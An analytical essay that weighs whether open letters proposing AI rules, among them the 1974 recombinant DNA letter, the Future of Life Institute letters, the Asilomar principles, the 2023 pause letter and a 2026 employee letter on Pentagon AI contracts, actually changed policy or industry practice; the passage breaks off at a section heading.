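# Open letters proposing AI standards and their influence on policy and industry practice

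## What an open letter can do and how its influence is judged

An open letter has named signatories and an addressee, but it is published for anyone to read. Scientists have used open letters for decades to raise concerns with governments and with one another. Since 2015, research institutes, groups of academics and employees of technology companies have used them to ask for rules on artificial intelligence (AI). These letters range from a single sentence to pages of technical demands, and a few have gathered tens of thousands of signatures.

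It is harder to establish what the letters achieved than how many people signed them. Launching a letter brings press coverage, which is easy to mistake for influence. In a Lund University thesis on climate scholars, Carin Graminius treats open letters as a form of research communication that researchers use both to convey information and to press for urgent action. This dual purpose makes letters hard to assess, since a letter may inform many readers without changing any decision.

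### Requests and standards

Most letters combine a warning with a request, the specific thing the signatories want a developer or a government to do. Anyone can agree with a warning without committing to anything, but a request is something the addressee can grant or refuse, and others can check later whether it was granted.

Many AI letters ask for standards, a term that Roberts and Ziosi define in both a narrow and a wide sense in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*. In the narrow sense, used by the International Organisation for Standardisation (ISO), a standard is a document of rules or guidelines "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". The political scientists Büthe and Mattli use the word more widely, for any rule by which an expert body prescribes the quality or performance of a practice, procedure or product. Their definition covers the work of business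 consortia and open-source communities. A definition between these two is the most practical for judging letters. Under it, a standard is a stated rule for how to do something, against which an outsider can check conduct, and a formal standard is one that a recognised standards body has issued.

A formal standard is not binding by itself. It gains force when legislators refer to it, customers insist on a certificate, or trade rules encourage countries to adopt it. In the European Union, a company that follows standards from the bodies CEN and CENELEC will be presumed to comply with the AI Act unless someone shows otherwise. Without such incentives, few companies adopt standards. The 50 standards experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said take-up of international AI standards was low, partly because industry consortia and government institutes publish guidance on the same topics.

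Developing a formal standard also takes time. In June 2026, the American National Standards Institute's notice *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) was still inviting people to join new work on a framework for the risks of the most advanced general-purpose systems. Signatories who ask for a formal standard are therefore asking a committee to write one, and no one can predict what it will contain.

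### How a letter is made

A small group usually writes the draft and sends it privately to a few people whose names will persuade others. Those early signatories have the most power over the text, because they can refuse to sign until the drafters change it. The organisers then either close the list or open it to the public. If they open it, they have to check that each signatory exists and actually signed, for instance by writing to a work address. The 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training collected false names in its first days. Finally, the organisers launch the letter, ideally after alerting journalists and while a political decision is pending.

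A reader sees none of this, only the text and a list of names. A letter to the US Congress on AI and copyright shows what the list can leave out. On 11 September 2023, eleven organisations and twelve individuals urged members of both chambers not to pass new copyright laws for AI, especially any that would require developers to get permission for the material they use to train their models. They argued that the courts could apply existing doctrine. The letter, *Generative AI and Copyright* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), describes the signatories as a coalition of public interest organisations, creators and academics. They included the American Library Association, Creative Commons, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and law professors from Stanford, Emory and New York University.

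Six weeks later, Politico published Brendan Bordelon's report on the letter's origins, which Currier (2023) highlighted the next day in *The fingerprints on a letter to Congress about AI*. Sy Damle, a copyright lawyer at Latham & Watkins, was reportedly behind the letter. According to Law360's *The Latham Atty Reportedly Behind AI Letter To Congress*, he represented OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and other large technology companies. OpenAI told Politico that it had no part in commissioning or drafting the letter, and Latham told Law360 that Damle was not immediately available for comment. Two years later, The American Prospect's *Progressive Tech Group Asks Trump to Block AI Copyright Cases* (2025) still described the letter as Damle's work.

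A congressional office with no time to study copyright doctrine relies on the list of signatories as evidence. Agreement among twenty-three parties is strong evidence if each reached the conclusion separately, but weaker if they signed a text that one advocate circulated. How much weaker depends on facts about the drafting that the office does not have. The argument itself does not become worse because an interested party's lawyer wrote it down, and the signatories may well have held these views for years.

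### Four ways a letter could work

Most obviously, an open letter can put an issue on the agenda, so that officials who had not thought about it now have to.

An open letter can also show people who privately hold a view that others share it. Sunetra Gupta, an Oxford epidemiologist, co-wrote the Great Barrington Declaration, a 2020 statement against Covid lockdowns. She told Times Higher Education that it had "opened the door" for scientists who had previously felt held back (*Are open letters an appropriate channel for scientific debate?*). In the same article, the epidemiologist Deepti Gurdasani objected that readers should judge scientific letters by the quality of their evidence, not the number of signatories. The two claims are compatible, because a long list of signatories can embolden people whether or not the letter is right.

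Open letters can also supply wording for rules. Lawmakers and officials are short of time and expertise, so they may put a request into a rule with few changes if it is written in language they can use.

Finally, a letter can make it easier for competitors to act together. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, learned in the early 1970s why acting alone may fail. He had given up a plan to put genes from a tumour virus into bacteria because he could not be sure that it was safe. Time's *Doomsday* recounts that two years later other scientists were requesting the materials for the same kind of experiment. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled. He had given up a line of research without protecting anyone. If everyone stops at once, no one loses ground to a rival. A company considering a safety measure that its competitors might skip faces much the same problem as Berg did.

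Open letters can be compared with the other means companies have of influencing policy. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with experts from government, universities and civil society about how industry shapes US policy on general-purpose AI. It focuses on regulatory capture, defined as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. Most interviewees did not think capture had already happened. They named agenda-setting as one of the most important channels of influence in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academia in 10, information management (chiefly withholding what a company knows about its systems) in 9, and the status of industry figures and influence over the media in 7 each.

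A letter works through some of these channels by setting agendas, drawing on the standing of its signatories and attracting press coverage. It is no substitute for advocacy, which interviewees described as dinners, private meetings and panels, repeated for as long as a bill is under consideration. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. They also note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, which is a good reason to treat corporate signatures with some caution. Companies can use letters as well. One interviewee called perceived industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", and a joint letter is an easy way to create that perception.

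The counts have limits. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels before asking which were relevant, and none of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. A channel that 15 interviewees mentioned is also not necessarily more powerful than one that 7 mentioned.

### Does outside pressure move policymakers?

There is quantitative evidence on agenda-setting, though it concerns public messages in general rather than open letters. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected about 4.9 million Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI, the 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles, all from 2017 to 2019. Schiff used keyword lists to mark which items framed AI as a matter of ethics, innovation or competition with other countries, then fitted time-series models to the weekly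 totals to see whether a rise in one group's attention went with a rise in another's.

In a week when public posting about AI rose by one standard deviation, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more messages on it than their usual 6.7, an increase of 22%. Congress's effect on the public was about 2%. The public's effect on Congress was 20% for posts about innovation, 13% for ethics and 4% for competition, but the last two figures were not statistically distinguishable from zero. A second model, which looked at effects in later weeks and included all three groups at once, showed the same pattern. Schiff concludes that the public leads congressional attention to AI in general but has no special role in drawing attention to AI ethics.

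That would be discouraging for people who write letters about AI's dangers, but the result is weaker than it sounds. Congress produced only about two posts a week on AI ethics, so the data could easily miss a moderate effect. Posting is also very different from legislating, and Schiff himself warns against a causal reading, since an outside event could influence both the public and Congress. The study also found that over the three years, the ethics share of congressional posts on AI rose from almost nothing to about half, without tracking the public's posts. Expert appeals are one of many possible explanations for this rise, but the study didn't measure them.

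An experiment gives stronger evidence of cause. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some offices received a story, some received expert information, and a control group received background on the think tank. Compared with the control message, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. An ethical framing did as well as an economic one. An unsolicited message from outside can therefore win a legislator's attention, but only individual cases can show whether that attention leads to a rule.

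### The four tests

To credit a letter with a decision, four things should hold.

1. Time order: the decision came after the letter, and the decision-maker had not already settled on it.
2. Match of wording or content: the decision resembles the request in some specific way that general concern about the subject would not produce.
3. Acknowledgement: the people who made the decision say that the letter played a part.
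4. No better rival explanation: nothing else, such as a scandal, a lawsuit, a lobbying campaign or a plan already under way, accounts for the decision as well or better.

A letter can precede a policy and match it by luck, or because it asked for something that was already coming. Revera's *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the US Justice Department took OpenAI's side in the consolidated copyright litigation over AI training. The department's position came after the 2023 letter to Congress and agrees with much of it, but OpenAI was a party to the case and had its own lawyers to make the argument, so there is little reason to credit the letter. Acknowledgement can overstate or understate a letter's influence, because officials like to cite distinguished names for decisions they have already made, and a company may adopt a critic's proposal without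 saying so. The hardest part is looking for rival explanations, and that search is never quite complete.

### The tests at work: the Berg letter of 1974

The best-documented case concerns recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms in a test tube. In 1973 scientists at a conference on nucleic acids asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into its hazards. The Academy's president turned to Berg, who gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. Their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science* that July with eleven signatures.

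They asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxins, or that would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA able to copy itself. They also asked scientists to think carefully before joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA. They wanted the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of such work, to consider setting up an advisory committee, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. They conceded that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

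The order of events supports the view that the letter had influence. The government established the NIH committee on 7 October 1974, a little over ten weeks after publication. The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, where the Future of Life Institute held its own meeting on AI principles in 2017. NIH issued research guidelines on 23 June 1976.

The match is closest for the committee. Berg and colleagues asked for a body to oversee a programme evaluating the hazards, develop procedures to limit the spread of the molecules, and devise "guidelines to be followed by investigators working with potentially hazardous" material. The committee's official terms of reference contained the same three tasks in nearly the same words, which is clear textual evidence of the letter's influence.

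The guidelines themselves match the letter much less closely. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, participants at Asilomar agreed that containment should be part of an experiment's design and should fit the estimated risk. The NIH committee then debated three versions of detailed rules and settled on a scale of laboratory precautions from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, with airlocks and showers on exit, and a parallel scale for how poorly the bacteria could survive outside the laboratory. The letter contained none of this. NIH (1976) noted in its announcement that the Asilomar recommendations would have allowed research under less strict conditions. Britain faced the same hazards but wrote guidelines in a quite different form.

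Government sources repeatedly acknowledge the letter's role. The same NIH announcement traces the guidelines to the scientists who had called for a moratorium and a committee in 1974. In another NIH text, director Donald Fredrickson wrote that the committee was formed "in response to the National Academy of Sciences", and the Congressional Research Service (1982) gave the same origin.

There are rival explanations, though. Scientists at a summer school in Sicily had argued about the hazards until midnight in 1971, as *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts, and the press was already discussing genetic engineering widely, according to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*. These explain why somebody would have acted eventually, but not why a committee with those three tasks was formed that October. Fear of local restrictions explains at least part of the timing of the guidelines. Fredrickson,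 in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, recalls that by 1976 the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar "were losing their hold" and that opponents in several communities were threatening local regulation or outright bans. He issued the guidelines without waiting for an environmental impact statement.

The Academy's own authority is a rival explanation that is harder to dismiss. Berg's group wrote on the Academy's behalf, and a private report with the same backing might have led NIH to set up the same committee. Publication mattered most for the moratorium, since only a public appeal could reach every laboratory that might run the experiments. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium "universally observed". The Library is part of NIH and so is not a neutral source, but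 there is no other obvious explanation for why researchers would have stopped. Berg helped to organise the meeting himself, so the fact that it took place shows that the group kept its word but is weak evidence of its influence over others.

The letter therefore deserves strong credit for the moratorium, shares credit for the committee with the Academy, and had a real but weaker influence on the guidelines. It also had advantages that are hard to reproduce. Its signers were among the scientists who would have done the experiments, and they asked to defer only two narrow types. Most importantly, NIH funded the vast majority of the research and could withhold its grants, though its rules were binding only on the work it funded. Legislators introduced twelve bills to regulate the research in the 1977–78 Congress, but scientists lobbied hard against them and none became law.

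## The Future of Life Institute's first letters and the Asilomar principles, 2015–2018

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute was a volunteer-run non-profit, less than a year old, that aimed to reduce threats to humanity's existence. Over the next three and a half years it organised four public texts on AI: a letter about research, a letter about weapons, a list of principles and a pledge.

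### Research priorities, January 2015

The institute published its first letter on 11 January, a week after it held a private conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), who ran a centre on existential risk at Cambridge, wrote that the meeting also produced a set of research priorities covering technical, legal and economic problems.

In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015) wrote that research on how to make AI systems robust and beneficial was "both important and timely" and that people could start on concrete parts of it at once, in fields from economics and law to computer security. A companion article of the same name (2016) gave many examples of such work. The signatories' request was modest, with no call to stop anything and no specified sum of money, deadline or rule.

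The letter's request was mild enough to attract people who agreed on little else. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists over 70 first signatories, including all three founders of Google's laboratory DeepMind, the president of the main scientific society for AI, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. It also lists Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who were known for warning about machines more capable than people. The Future of Life Institute later counted 11,251 signatures.

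Four days after the letter was published, Elon Musk, who had signed it, announced a $10 million donation for research grants to carry out what it called for, with the institute administering them, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported at the time. In July 2015 the institute announced its first awards, about $7 million for 37 projects.

The grants seem to clearly pass three of the four tests, since they came after the letter, they paid for the kind of research it described, and the donor linked the two. The fourth is harder to pass because there is a rival explanation. Musk had attended the Puerto Rico conference, and four days is a short time to decide on a gift of that size. It is at least as likely that the conference persuaded him and led to both the letter and the donation. The letter may also have made safety research more respectable among AI scientists, but the grants are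 not evidence of that.

### A ban on autonomous weapons, July 2015

The second letter made a much more specific request about autonomous weapons, which, once switched on, select and attack targets without a person approving the strike. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator of such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. A drone whose pilot chooses the targets remotely is not autonomous in this sense.

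According to GBH (2015), the letter was the idea of Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had also signed the January letter. He and Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, presented it on 28 July at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires. The signatories asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". In *Open letter on AI weapons*, the institute's co-founder reported over 1,700 signatures from AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 from other people (Tegmark, 2015). The total later reached 20,171, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015). Of these signatories, 2,981, or about one in seven, worked in AI or robotics. They included DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and 14 current or former presidents of professional bodies in the field.

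Only governments could grant this request, and some were already discussing it. States had met in Geneva that April under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of arms. Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that he and his colleagues hoped to "help move the UN talks along". They had a precedent in the convention's 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons.

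The request is specific enough for a government to refuse, unlike the January letter, but it doesn't define "offensive" or "meaningful". Most military equipment can serve both attack and defence, so "offensive" doesn't identify a class of hardware. "Meaningful" is harder to define. If a commander switches on a weapon, knows roughly what it will target and has limited it to a certain area, some governments would call that meaningful control and others would not.

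### The Asilomar principles, 2017

In early January 2017 the institute brought academics and company leaders to Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975 after the Berg letter. The aim was to find out whether people in AI shared any view of how to manage the technology. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers read reports on the benefits and dangers of AI, made a long list of the opinions in them and condensed it into candidate principles. Attendees then discussed and reworded the candidates in small groups and voted on the results. A principle stayed on the list only if at least 90% of attendees supported it.

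Twenty-three principles made the final list, under three headings: research issues, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. The Future of Life Institute then opened the list for public signature, and an early count on its website shows that 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others had signed. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, called the meeting a "standard-setting exercise in a field that has no cohesive identity" (Stanford CIS, *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*).

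It is doubtful that the exercise set any standards, because an outsider cannot check conduct against most of the principles. Under the tenth principle, designers should make sure that highly autonomous systems have goals and behaviour that "align with human values". Mind Matters (2021), an opinion site hostile to the whole project, asked which values these are and who selects them. Without an answer, critics cannot disprove any developer's claim to comply. The last principle, which reserves superintelligence for "widely shared ethical ideals" and the benefit of all humanity, has the same defect. Under the second principle, investment in AI should come with funding for research on its beneficial use, but there is no figure, so a company that spent a thousandth of its budget this way could also claim to comply.

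A few principles are specific enough for an inspector to work with, at least roughly. Under the seventh, people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. Under the eighth, a system that takes part in a judicial decision should give an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*, criticised these two as "much too narrow" because they would not reveal what the most powerful systems are for or how they work. He has a point about coverage, but their narrowness also makes them possible to check.

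The voting rule probably explains much of the vagueness. Because each principle needed 90% support, slightly more than a tenth of the participants could block it. Some people would have reason to vote against a spending figure or a duty to admit inspectors, but hardly anybody objects to shared benefit. The rule served the organisers' aim of finding common ground but was a poor way to produce obligations.

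California's legislature nevertheless endorsed all 23 principles in August 2018, in a resolution that named them as guiding values for developing AI and making policy about it. A second resolution, from 2023, reprints the whole list, according to the text on LegiScan, and a California State Assembly committee analysis of it describes the principles as a way to encourage AI tools that improve people's lives. The endorsement passes all four tests of the institute's influence, since it came after the principles, the wording is identical, the legislators named their source, and they had no other reason to adopt these particular sentences. The tests therefore establish that the principles caused the decision, but the decision had almost no practical content because a resolution of this kind is not a law and requires nothing of agencies or companies.

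The case for influence on companies is weaker. Employee protests better explain the AI principles Google published in June 2018, seventeen months after Asilomar, although several senior people at DeepMind had signed the institute's list. That spring, thousands of Google employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that Google then let the contract expire and issued its principles, which ruled out technology designed to cause harm.

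### The pledge of July 2018

A month later, at an AI conference in Stockholm, the institute published its Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge. The signatories repeated the call for governments to adopt laws against such weapons and promised not to take part in or support developing, making, trading or using them. At launch, the institute counted around 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals as signatories, including Musk and the three founders of DeepMind.

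This was a voluntary commitment that signatories could keep without waiting for the Geneva talks. Nobody monitored compliance, and there was no penalty for breaking it. Most signatories had presumably never planned to build weapons, so they could keep the promise without changing their plans. Google's retreat from Maven came too early for the pledge to have caused it. Showing that the pledge affected industry would require finding a signatory who turned down military work they would otherwise have accepted and gave the pledge as the reason. Companies seldom publicise such refusals, so the absence of well-known cases doesn't prove that the pledge had no effect, but there is very little evidence that it did.

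### The UN talks up to November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, first in informal meetings and then in a formal group of experts set up at the end of 2016. The convention works by consensus among its 128 member states, so any one of them can block a proposal.

By 2026 the expert group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but had not decided whether it would be binding. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) then proposed that the convention's review conference in November open formal negotiations on a binding instrument. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries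 wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that Russia's procedural objections forced several meetings to be cancelled earlier in the week.

The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the expert group has two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the outcome a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross considered it a missed opportunity. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict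 the rest. No treaty deals specifically with autonomy, but the ordinary laws of war apply to these weapons, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm.

More than eleven years after the Buenos Aires letter, then, its request remains unmet, and there is no ban whose origin one could trace. A weaker claim would be that the letter helped to keep the talks going and moved more states towards a treaty. Even this is difficult to support:

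- The talks began a year before the letter.
- The match is close but not distinctive, because campaigners had been asking for a ban, and using the phrase "meaningful human control", since 2013.
- The warmest acknowledgement came from an ally, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), which welcomed the letter as a boost to a movement already growing.
- The Red Cross, the Secretary-General and governments such as Austria's and Brazil's have all pressed for rules for years, with seats in the room or direct access to it.

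The letter was evidence that people who build AI shared the campaigners' fears. That probably helped a little, but it gave the United States and Russia no reason to change their position, because military powers didn't need scientists' approval.

### "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026

Employees at Google and OpenAI instead targeted their companies' contracts with the US military. In July 2025 the Pentagon had signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for AI prototypes with uses from logistics to "warfighting". *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents from these agreements, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to bring the companies' models onto its classified networks on broader terms. Anthropic refused to allow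 its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the terms or risk losing its government contracts, according to Anadolu Agency's *OpenAI ve Google çalışanlarından Pentagon'un yapay zeka taleplerine karşı açık mektup*.

The employees' letter appeared just before the deadline. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* quotes their request that the leaders of Google and OpenAI "put aside their differences and stand together". They also asked the leaders to keep refusing the same two uses. They reasoned that the Pentagon was frightening each company with the prospect that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote. They meant the letter to solve the problem Paul Berg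 had run into when he held back alone.

The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reported nearly 50 signatures from OpenAI and 175 from Google in the first days, and Kim (2026), in *“우리는 분열하지 않는다” 구글·오픈AI 직원 957명 집단 반발*, put the total at 957 by 4 March. Unlike most people who signed in 2015, they all worked for the companies they were addressing. More than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean.

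The common front lasted about a day. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims the same two red lines as Anthropic and adds a third, against high-stakes automated decisions. The contract permits "all lawful purposes". It bars the military from using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", which other rules already prohibit. OpenAI replies that the contract holds the Pentagon to those rules as they stand today, even if the government later relaxes them. It also says its models will run only in the cloud, under its own safety controls and with its own staff involved,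 whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* disputes that the contract secures these limits, particularly on surveillance.

On 2 March OpenAI published an amendment under which the military may not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the military buys. This is the closest the employees came to a success, since the amendment followed their letter and matches half of their request. But OpenAI didn't credit them, and Kim links the change to the wider public controversy over surveillance. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff around the time the letter appeared that he was already seeking the limits Anthropic wanted. The match in content is also weak evidence of the employees'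 influence, because they had taken both limits from Anthropic's position. Their letter may have added pressure, but it is impossible to say how much.

Google signed on 27 April. *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that the company confirmed to Bloomberg that it had amended its Pentagon contract. The new terms allow "any lawful government purpose". IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* notes that they also contain language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the agreement reportedly gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, which adds that Reuters could not verify this. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026)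 cites reporting that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. If these reports are right, the contract includes the two limits employees wanted but gives them no means of enforcing those limits.

A protest at Google worked in 2018, but one in 2026 failed. Fortune (2026) points out that by then the company could say its competitors had accepted similar terms and that refusing carried legal and business risks, which Anthropic's treatment had made plain. Google had also dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025, so employees could no longer hold the company to its own published rule. DW reported that on 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks and left Anthropic out.

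The employees had appealed to companies, which could act much faster than a UN conference and were each free to refuse. Yet they needed every company to hold out, because one willing supplier is enough to give the Pentagon what it wants. The campaigners in Geneva have a similar problem, since they need every state to agree and one military power can block a treaty. A law would solve the employees' problem within the United States by binding all suppliers at once, but that April, Axios reported that limits on military AI were stalled in Congress.

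The dispute continued inside Google. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who had publicly criticised the deal, left the company. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he recounts that senior managers had insisted Google would not give in. Two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned that autumn. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have "limited visibility" into how the Pentagon was using its models. If so, the pledge that DeepMind's founders signed in 2018 is now very hard to check. There is no public evidence that Google's models select targets by themselves, but on a classified network Google itself might not know if they did.

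## The 2023 letters on a pause and on extinction risk

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on the market. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement about the risk of human extinction. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the letter calling for a pause, but they did sign the May statement, which proposed no specific action.

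### A halt and a set of audited rules

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

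The second request was that developers and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also asked governments for measures including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

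A company could pause training for six months without adopting audited protocols, or the reverse. Most of the public debate was about the pause, but the call for outside audits turned out to have better prospects.

"Pause Giant AI Experiments" cited OpenAI's own words in support of a pause. The company had recently written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to limit growth in the computing power they use. The letter agreed and said "that point is now."

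Neither request set a standard that an outsider could check. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, complained that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The institute answered in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) that the total computation used in training is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. This would work in principle, but the institute did not propose a threshold. OpenAI had not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, so a competitor willing to pause would not have known exactly where to stop. The institute later relied on an outside estimate.

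The second request, that systems be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", was even harder to meet. That is the standard of proof in criminal trials, and nobody had a test that could meet it for a language model. In a footnote, the drafters claimed "ample legal precedent" and cited the OECD's AI principles, under which systems should not pose an unreasonable safety risk. That is a much lower standard, and the principles are not binding.

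### Signatures, real and false

The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. Everyone else first learned of it when the organisers asked them to sign. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, and Reuters counted over 1,800 two days later. The institute's website now shows 31,810 signatures.

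Some early signatures on the pause letter were false. Sam Altman and Bill Gates appeared near the top of the list before the press embargo ended, according to Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*. Altman's name was especially odd because signing would have meant calling on his own company to stop work. Other false signatures included those of Xi Jinping, the president of China, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who publicly opposed the letter (Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*).

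Anthony Aguirre, who organised the letter, told Pirate Wires that the Altman and Gates signatures were fake. The institute said someone had shared the embargoed text on social media before the institute was ready to check names. It said it had since improved the process, but it vouched only for the signatories shown at the top of the list. The false names make the total number of signatures a poor measure of support, but they don't discredit the genuine ones, and nobody seriously disputes that Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk signed.

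### What the early signatories expected

A larger problem with counting signatures is that people can sign for very different reasons. Within weeks, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) looked into this in *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023). They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. Of the 143 people contacted, 37 contributed, 21 in interviews and the rest through online forms. The contributors included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads.

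Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, said he didn't believe anyone who signed would expect one. Several had serious doubts about the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. A large majority did not share the fears of an apocalypse expressed in the letter. They worried more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies.

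They signed because they thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted somebody to notice. Some hoped to give developers an excuse for caution. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, said the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious", and he thought companies had slowed down, though he admitted this was impossible to know. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist, was really addressing governments: "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." All agreed that AI could not be left entirely to the free market, but their preferred rules ranged from greater openness about training data to controls like those on nuclear weapons.

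Struckman and Kupiec wrote this paper for a university course, without peer review, and they concede that their sample was tiny and biased. Three-quarters of the people they wrote to did not contribute, and those with mixed feelings may have been the most eager to explain themselves. We therefore can't use the interviews to estimate what share of the 31,810 signatories wanted a pause. The interviews do show that some of the experts whose names impressed journalists rejected the letter's main request, and a legislator reading the list could not have known which ones.

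The interviews also make the letter harder to judge, because if its purpose was to attract attention, the absence of a pause was not a failure. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who signed, says in Analytics India Magazine's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure* that the letter succeeded because he and the reporter were discussing it at all, a standard that any letter would meet if it drew a journalist's interest.

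There is little evidence that the pause letter had a lasting effect on public opinion. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* claimed six months later that the debate had "deepened public unease" and helped to normalise talk of deep fears about AI, but it cited no study. Polls showed that voters worried about AI, but by then millions of people had also tried ChatGPT, and newspapers were covering it heavily. To separate the letter's effect from ChatGPT's, researchers would need to have polled people just before and just after the letter appeared, or shown it to some people and not others.

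### OpenAI and Washington reply

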